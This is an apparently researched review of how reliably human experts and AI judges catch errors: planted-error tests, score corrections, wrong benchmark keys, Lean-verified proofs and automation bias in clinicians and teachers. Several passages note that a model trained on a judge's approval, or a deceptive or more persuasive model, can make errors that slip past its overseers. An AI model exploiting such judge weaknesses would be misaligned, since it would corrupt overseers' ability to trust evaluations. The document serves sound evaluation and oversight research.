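Extra complaints also don't lower a reviewer's catch rate. A review that lists 13 planted errors and nothing else gets the same catch rate as one that lists them with 40 other objections. False alarms are hard to count here, because a complaint about something other than a planted error may point to a real flaw in the original trial. In practice, false alarms matter a lot. In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), the bioinformatician Heng Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points,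 each of which the authors had to answer. Li also cites a survey in which authors at the AAAI-26 conference preferred AI reviews in more categories than human ones, but named nitpicking, verbosity and weak judgment of the big picture as the AI's main faults.

Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the test has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. That objection is fair when the question is whether a paper is important, but weaker when the question is how much a human reader protects against hidden mistakes, because the reviewers failed to find them.

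### Bugs in code and flaws in AI solutions

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than qualified, paid human reviewers did, but unlike them, it had been trained on inserted bugs. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

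*FindTheFlaws*, the collection of expert-checked solutions from the opening section, later extended the comparison beyond code, with results for a few human experts as well as AI models. Recchia and colleagues counted a flaw as found only if the checker identified the right error.

| Material with a known flaw | Human checkers | Flaws found by humans | Flaws found by the best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
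| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | Experts | 60% | 77% |
| The same, but only flawed arguments with the right conclusion | Experts | 26% | 40% |
| Answers on law, checked sentence by sentence | Experts | 59% | 82% |
| Answers on Lojban, checked sentence by sentence | One expert | 87% | 87% |
| Answers on surgery, checked sentence by sentence | Majority of three clinicians | 85% | 82% |

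The clinician in the first row also had trouble deciding which answers were flawed. The clinician's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the checker picked out the correct answers, was 0.55. Approving every answer would have scored 0.44, and the best model scored 0.94. This was only one clinician, and Recchia and colleagues point out that a panel might have done better. They had selected the questions to be hard for AI, and several clinicians had contributed to the reference answers.

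Flaws in arguments that reach the right conclusion seem to be particularly hard for both people and models to catch. A right conclusion doesn't give the checker a reason to go back and look for the faulty step, as a wrong one would. Some of the 26% may also come from ambiguity, since human experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments.

People did best on Lojban and surgery, where they had to judge each sentence. This may help by keeping them from skimming, but the table can't show that it does, because the subjects, experts and errors also differed, and people scored only 59% on law with the same procedure.

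### Correcting a score for an imperfect judge

Once researchers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate how far the judge's verdicts distort a model's score. Let t be the share of the model's outputs that are really right. Let s be the share of right outputs that the judge approves, often called sensitivity, and let a be the false approval rate. The share of outputs that the judge approves is then

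r = s × t + a × (1 − t)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge approves 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge would approve 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73 of the answers, so people would report an accuracy of 73%.

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (r − a) / (s − a)

Here that is (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60. The same correction has been standard for medical screening tests since the 1970s. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges, and the algebra is the same for human judges.

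The gap s − a also determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the score. With the rates above, a model whose true accuracy rises by 10 points scores only 5.5 points higher. With the video experts' rates (s = 0.90 and a = 0.56), a system that is right half the time would score 73%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 87%. If a judge approves right and wrong outputs equally often, the gap is zero and nobody can recover the true accuracy from the verdicts.

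Comparing two models without any correction is safe only if the judge treats both alike. In that case the gap between the models shrinks but the better one still comes out ahead. Now suppose that Model B is right less often than Model A but writes more convincingly, so that the judge approves more of its wrong answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy (t) | 60% | 55% |
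| Right answers approved (s) | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers approved (a) | 40% | 55% |
| Reported accuracy (r) | 73% | 77% |
| Corrected with Model A's rates | 60% | 67% |
| Corrected with its own rates | 60% | 55% |

Model B, the worse model, scores four points higher. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on Model A widens its lead to seven points. The same can happen with two versions of one model. If training leaves Model A's accuracy at 60% but raises the false approval rate from 40% to 55%, its score will rise from 73% to 79%, and the developer will think the model has improved.

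The correction also costs a lot of precision. If the judge rates M outputs, and researchers measure s on n₁ outputs known to be right and a on n₀ known to be wrong, Choi and colleagues' approximation gives

standard error of t = √[ r(1 − r)/M + t²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/n₀ ] / (s − a)

With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 known cases of each kind, the standard error for Model A is about 5 percentage points, so the estimate of 60% could easily be off by 10 points. Without the correction, the standard error is only 1.4 points, but the score is 13 points too high. Having the judge rate more outputs hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number, the uncertainty about s and a would leave a standard error of 4.3 points.

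If reliable experts are available, it may be better to have them check outputs directly than to correct a weaker judge's results. Expert checks of 200 randomly chosen outputs would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is smaller than the error from correcting the judge with 200 known cases. Choi and colleagues found that direct checking was usually better than correcting AI judges, too. On one benchmark, correction would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge, and on a second benchmark it would have done so for none. Some of the judges that didn't reduce the number of labels needed had high overall accuracy but approved too many wrong answers. Planted errors make correction cheaper because researchers can produce wrong outputs without paying experts to find them.

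### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The correction works only if the judge catches planted errors at the same rate as the model's real errors. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and misses 40% of planted errors but 60% of real ones. A score of 73% should then be corrected to (0.73 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 37%, but a researcher who relied on planted errors would report 60%.

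Planted errors can be too easy to catch. Changing one line of a report may make it contradict the rest, and experimenters tend to choose errors that they can prove are errors. Dong and colleagues removed any planted error that an expert would have needed outside knowledge to spot. This made the test fair to the experts but excluded a kind of error they may miss in practice. One of the videos happened to contain such an error. Its narration put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts, rating the video without help, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI flagged it. This is only one case, and the experts were rating a video, whereas the planted errors were in the AI's ratings. Still, a 44% catch rate on screened errors probably overstates how often experts would catch errors like this one.

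Planted errors can also be too hard to catch, if the experimenter picks the subtlest mistakes while the model's own mistakes are mostly obvious. Researchers can get some idea of the difference by also testing people on natural errors. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's own coding errors, and the errors in the medical answers of *FindTheFlaws* were all made by AI models unprompted. For trial reports, *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, somewhat below the 27% for planted errors. The figures are only roughly comparable, because leaving out a detail isn't the same as using a bad method, but they give no sign that reviewers do much better on real faults.

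Planted errors are also usually more frequent than natural ones. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of the AI's ratings, but only 6 of the 86 ratings they left alone (7%) were off by more than a point. If the experts' catch and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 75% of their objections would be mistaken at the natural error rate, compared with about 41% in the test. Those rates may change, though, because people who rarely see errors may check less carefully. Dong and colleagues left the six natural errors out of the detection test. Including them would have allowed a small direct comparison with the planted ones.

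Real errors can also change in response to the judge. Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws they planted may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained to win debates. If developers train a model on a judge's approval, the errors that the judge catches will become rarer and the ones that the judge misses will remain. The false approval rate on real errors can then rise while the judge's score on an old set of planted errors stays the same. To notice this, developers would have to keep sampling new outputs that the judge approved and have more careful experts recheck them.

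## How often expert answer keys turn out to be wrong

Planted errors give an experimenter some known answers, but most tests of AI models and their judges rely on an answer key, which is usually the judgment of one or a few experts. Correcting for an imperfect judge requires outputs already known to be right or wrong, so the correction can't help if the key is wrong.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors had to write out a full solution to every question they submitted. In several cases, this exposed a mistake and the contributor changed the answer. Contributors found more errors, some major, when they read one another's questions alongside the models' answers. Many answer keys are checked less thoroughly. For *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of whether models know current Australian clinical policy, one general practitioner wrote all the keys. According to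 the paper, two wrong keys among the leading model's correct answers would change its conclusion.

### Blaming the model, the grader or the key

When a benchmark marks a model's answer wrong, the model may have made a mistake, or the grader, usually a program or another AI model, may have missed that the answer matches the key. The key itself may also be wrong, or the question may be too vague to have one answer.

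*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), an audit by a team based at Yale University, sorted failures into benchmark errors, grader errors and model errors. Physicists reviewed questions from six physics benchmarks, together with the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. If a question was poorly posed or its key was wrong, they recorded a benchmark error, whatever the model had answered. Otherwise, they recorded a grader error if the model's answer was right and a model error if it was wrong.

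A benchmark error doesn't mean the model was right. A model can give a bad answer to a flawed question, and that case still counts as a benchmark error.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 failures out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
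| UGPhysics | 22 failures out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 out of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in many subjects. The reviewers attributed only 8 of the model's 98 failures on HLE-Physics to mistakes by the model. They judged 86 questions defective, which is 43% of the 202 text-only questions. The true share could be higher because they didn't review every question.

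Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders follow fixed rules. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key, but the grading program gave no credit.

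### A question about four stars

One of the defective HLE questions concerns four stars. To one observer, the angle between every pair of stars looks the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° to both. If θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j, what is (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄)?

In special relativity, moving from one observer to the other multiplies 1 − cos θᵢⱼ by one factor that belongs to star i and another that belongs to star j. The products (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) each involve all four stars once, so they change by the same overall factor. They are equal for the first observer, who sees equal angles everywhere, so they must be equal for the second observer too. Rearranging gives

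(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

or about 0.59. GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The key was −√2, which is impossible, because 1 − cos θ is never negative. According to the reviewer, the reference solution had the right algebraic expression and went wrong in the final arithmetic.

Other defects are more debatable. A CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a standard model of a magnet without saying which of two common spin conventions it uses, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The reviewer counted this as a benchmark error and added the convention. Another specialist might have thought the intended convention was obvious. The count of 86 defective HLE questions includes missing assumptions as well as plain mistakes, so it isn't a count of wrong keys.

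### What the corrected scores measure

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts on HLE-Physics, up from 47.3%. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter questions, it averaged 87.2%, up from 61.0%. On CritPt, which covers research-level physics, its score rose from 32.3% (an average over five attempts) to 87.5%. These gains have different causes.

On HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 defective questions and tested the model on the other 116. The model had originally answered about 95 of the 202 questions correctly per attempt. If none of those 95 were among the dropped questions, the removal alone would have raised the score to 82%, so the whole gain could come from dropping questions the model had failed. Dropping them is right if they really were defective, but it makes the new score depend heavily on the reviewers' verdicts.

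The CMT-Benchmark comparison is cleaner because the reviewers repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions and dropped one, and the researchers used the same grading procedure before and after these changes.

On CritPt, most of the gap came from differences in evaluation. The official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. With those answers and the researchers' own grading, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions with their original wording. The choice of questions can't explain that high score, because even if the model had failed all 14 unreviewed questions, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the original figure. Without the official key, though, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from wrong official answers, from strict grading, or from mistakes in the reviewers' answers.

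### Wrong keys that the model matched

For four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt (up to five on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, one on the other two). This saved a lot of expert time, but the reviewers missed any wrong key that matched a wrong answer from the model, because that answer counted as correct and they never saw the question.

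Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, so it shows how many defects such a filter can miss. In the original evaluation, the model solved 36 questions at least once in four attempts. Reviewing only the other 14 would have missed at least 16 of the 30 defective questions. Some of those 16 may have lacked an assumption that the model happened to supply, and others may have had a wrong answer that the model also gave. Only the shared wrong answers inflate the model's score.

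The same problem could lower the corrected HLE-Physics score. At 78.7%, the model gets about 91 of the 116 remaining questions right per attempt. If 20 of the answers regularly marked correct matched a wrong key, the model's true score would be about 61%. The 20 is only illustrative, since nobody reviewed those questions.

Checking an answer key against more AI models can still leave errors undetected. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared twelve models' answers to medical questions. They inspected a question only if none of the twelve matched the key and at least eight agreed on the same other answer, so they would not have inspected a wrong key that even one model matched.

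In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had human experts review the 20 questions that models had answered worst on a multiple-choice bioengineering test, mixed with 20 that models had answered best. The reviewers, who didn't know which were which, flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal, so at least one flagged question was among those that models had answered best.

When models' answers differ from the key, the question is worth checking, but either could be wrong. On one *AusClinBench* question about rheumatic fever, 19 of 28 models gave an answer that matched the current guideline but not the key. On another, about billing, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition, automatic checks flagged 462 questions, partly because leading models had scored badly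 on them. Experts corrected 112 and found nothing wrong with the other 350.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for a more specific pattern, which is that stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. They model the chance that an AI model matches the key on a given question as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key at a rate near c, and the strongest at a rate near d. For a sound question d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and flag it if 0 fits better.

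One analysis used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to find questions whose keys might be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, according to another AI model's summary of several models' opinions. In one case, the answer marked correct stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The makers of newer benchmarks had copied some of the errors from older ones along with the questions.

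This method can't find a wrong key that every model matches. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which all the general-purpose models had given the same answer, mostly the one in the key. They also found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. An audit that looked only at this model's failures would have missed most of the errors.

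### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers who call a key wrong can also be mistaken, so the audit needs testing too. For the four benchmarks where the Yale team reviewed only failures, the reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the question, the key, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. They may have leaned towards a confident solution if they read it before working out their own, and so blamed the benchmark too often. This is unlikely to matter for the four stars, where a few lines of algebra settle the issue, but it could matter when a reviewer has to decide whether a question leaves out something essential.

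Reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark questions were asked to outline their own approach before reading the answer key. But each question had only one reviewer, so there is no measure of how often a second expert would have agreed.

On the other four benchmarks, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and chose the same label for 71%. A third reviewer settled the 56 disagreements. In 34 of these, one of the first two reviewers had blamed the benchmark and the other had blamed the grader, so neither thought the model was at fault. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in the other 22, or 11% of the failures that two people reviewed.

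On 13 HLE-Physics questions, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. These disputes outnumber the 8 model errors in the final count, so that count is far from certain. But even if all 13 disputes should have gone against the model, it would have made at most 21 real errors in 98 failures, and the main finding would stand. The larger risk is that both reviewers made the same mistake, since they had read the same AI review. Their agreement can't reveal such a mistake, as with the graders of mathematical proofs.

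*HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the choices of fictional characters. Three experts who had not helped write the questions answered 176 of them without seeing the key, and all three matched it on 157. A fourth expert then reviewed the other 19 and upheld the key each time. The 157 blind matches are good evidence that the key is right, but the 19 later verdicts are weaker evidence because the fourth expert knew the key's answers.

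### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, including those that models had answered correctly. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several AI models also tried each question up to eight times, to identify answers that none of them could reproduce. In-house experts then made the final decision on each question and accepted 668 unchanged.

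The remaining questions went on to repair if they seemed fixable. Two separate teams of experts each proposed a correction, starting with the question, then the solution, then the answer. In-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them, making as few changes as they could. They gave up on any repair that would have changed what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

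The remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, are neither verified nor repaired. Zhai and colleagues published them as an "uncertain" set, with notes on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it. Some depend on unstated assumptions, and the experts could not agree on others.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38.0 points on the text-only questions with such a change and 10.0 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 10.0/38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%.

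That is lower than the Yale team's 43% for physics, partly because the two projects treated doubt differently. The Yale reviewers had to give every failure one of three labels. In *HLE-Verified*, experts could leave a question undecided. Of the physics questions they did not accept at first, they called only 30% clearly well posed and marked most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong.

Some of the corrections are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks how often the target accepts the draft's proposals if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because real hardware introduces small rounding differences. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. The revision fits a question about the algorithm,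 but an engineer could defend the original.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can audit an expert's verdict more strictly by having a computer check every step of the argument. They write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for this purpose, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. Unlike a human reviewer, the program doesn't skip steps because of fatigue or trust in a respected colleague.

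In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

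Translating the published articles into Lean exposed errors in them. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables, and unstated conditions, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The biggest was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof relied on a false claim, to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) proves it a different way.

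The experts were right about the classification, but for 40 years the published argument for a key part of it was faulty. A record of correct conclusions is therefore weak evidence that experts have checked the reasoning.

Even when a proof is checked in Lean, a person still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. For the classification, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says, which is still far less to read than 15,000 pages. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions, and thought the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works.

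A Lean proof also doesn't have to follow the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is sound. Anyone auditing an expert's approval of a written proof therefore has to compare the two versions step by step.

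Few fields can use this kind of check, because it needs exact definitions and agreed rules for what follows from what. Even parts of mathematics aren't ready for it. According to Xena, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. In medicine or law, nobody can write down in a language like Lean what makes a treatment appropriate or a contract term reasonable. Physics is somewhere in between. A computer could have caught the arithmetic error in the question about the stars, but it couldn't have decided whether physicists reading the magnet question would all assume the same convention for spin.

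## How AI advice changes the verdicts of the people checking it

Some of the physicists who audited answer keys had read an AI's solution before they decided whether the key was wrong, which may have swayed them. Most overseers work this way, since they have to read an output to check it. An AI tool that marks a scan as clear may lead a radiologist to miss a fracture they would have found alone, but it may also point out a fracture in another scan that they would have missed. Researchers have to measure both effects to find out how AI advice changes human verdicts.

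### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance.

The two halves can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Its developer then adds fluent explanations, and overseers start to accept nearly everything:

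| Out of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Final verdicts that are right | 72 | 82 |
| AI errors let through | 8 | 14 |

Overall accuracy rises by ten points, even though overseers resist only half as much wrong advice as before. Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the 16 extra right answers they accept per 100 cases outweigh the 6 extra errors. Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy was the most common measure in the experiments they reviewed, and they warn that it can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

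Real explanations have had a milder version of this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants got no better at catching the AI's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore came from following right advice more often.

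A low resistance rate doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone, because people might have made the same mistakes alone. To separate the two, many experiments ask for a verdict before showing the AI's advice and another one afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures built from these pairs of verdicts:

relative self-reliance = right first verdicts kept against wrong advice / all right first verdicts that met wrong advice

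relative AI reliance = wrong first verdicts corrected after right advice / all wrong first verdicts that met right advice

Suppose the overseers in the right-hand column of the table were right at first on 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, and kept 6 of those verdicts. Their relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. They were already wrong on the other 8 cases, so the AI only confirmed their mistakes. Suppose also that they were wrong at first on 24 of the 80 cases with right advice, and changed their minds on 20 of those. Their relative AI reliance is then 20/24, or 83%. Overall, the advice led them to correct 20 verdicts and abandon 6 that were right.

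Asking overseers for a verdict before they see the AI's advice may change how they respond to it, because they then have a position to defend. In ordinary work, overseers usually see the AI's answer first, so nobody records what they would have decided without it.

### When trusting the AI is reasonable

Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. If an AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer working alone is right 70% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, the overseer does best by accepting every answer the AI gives.

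Automation bias is a failure to give contrary evidence enough weight. Suppose an overseer believes an AI's answer is 90% likely to be right, then notices something odd that is five times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The probability that the answer is right falls to 64%, so it is still reasonable to accept it. If the oddity were 20 times as common in wrong answers, the probability would fall to 31%, and the overseer should reject the answer. Accepting it anyway would be automation bias. If both answers turn out to be wrong, the two acceptances look identical in the records, although only the second was unreasonable.

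*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two problems, relying on an AI too much or too little and failing to tell its good advice from its bad advice. A warning may help an overseer who trusts the AI too much, but one who can't tell good advice from bad will respond by rejecting more of both, and may become less accurate. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) seem to have had the second problem, since they did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence.

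Experiments on automation bias often make participants' trust in AI look less reasonable than it was. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

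| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists could reasonably expect an eleventh, and an error rate of 30% would be a surprise. But they could also see the mammograms, and experience made a large difference to how often they rated them correctly when the AI was wrong, which is hard to explain by trust alone. The more experienced readers presumably saw more in the image that contradicted the AI, and were surer of what they saw.

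### Doctors who had trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which might be expected to help them check AI advice.

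Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. They intended the errors to be ones trained doctors could identify, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registration page for the trial on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician reports.

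Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

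These averages cover all six cases, but only three of them had errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice would have diagnosed about 62% of the cases with errors correctly, since the average of 62% and 90.5% is about 76%. The errors would then have lowered accuracy about twice as much as the gap between the averages suggests, though the physicians would still have been right in most of those cases.

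Qazi and colleagues conclude that errors in advice labeled as ChatGPT's lowered physicians' performance by inducing automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source, such as a textbook or a respected colleague, would also lead to more mistakes. The trial found that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but because both groups were told the advice came from ChatGPT, it couldn't test whether physicians would have resisted the same errors better if a person had made them.

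The study had no comparison group that got the same wrong recommendations, word for word, from a human specialist. Another group that got correct advice from the specialist would show whether physicians listen more to one source than to the other. If the errors did more harm when attributed to ChatGPT than to the specialist, and correct advice helped equally under either name, that would be good evidence of a bias specific to machines.

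The trial also needed a group with no advice, because its control group received correct recommendations. If unaided physicians would have diagnosed 75% of the cases correctly, right advice added about 15 points and wrong advice removed about 13. If they would have diagnosed 90% correctly, right advice added nothing and wrong advice removed 28 points. Doctors abandoning correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made would explain nearly all of the gap only in the second case.

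### Whether the AI label matters

In an earlier experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021, *Do as AI say*) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each participant got correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

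The radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. With wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although each physician saw wrong advice only twice, so a modest effect of the label could have gone unnoticed. The advice was also a short diagnosis, whereas ChatGPT writes fluent arguments. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave participants only correct advice and found that their diagnoses were more accurate when the label named an AI. Physicians may have relied more on advice they were told came from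 an AI. If so, the label would also make wrong advice more harmful, but the follow-up could not test this because it included no wrong advice.

The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. Asking overseers how much they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to predict how often they will accept its mistakes.

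The best evidence that labeling advice as AI-generated can affect people's verdicts comes from a study of teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked them for their own grade.

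| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair grade, AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a wrongly harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it than when they thought a colleague had. Goulas et al. estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction to a colleague's grade, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For wrongly lenient grades, the AI label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise enough that its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect did differ between harsh and lenient errors.

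The reason the effect appears with harsh grades and not lenient ones is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to the teachers' view of the AI's ability, and suggest that strictness makes a grader seem competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both scenarios. They collected these ratings after the teachers had finished grading, so some teachers may have been justifying the grades they had just given.

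The label had a small effect compared with the error in the proposed grade. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points from the fair grade. On average, final grades were still about 1.5 points off under either label when the proposed grade was too harsh, and more than 1.5 points off when it was too lenient, even though the answers in the exercise were already marked. Some of this gap may reflect the teachers' own grading habits, since no group graded the exercise without seeing a proposed grade.

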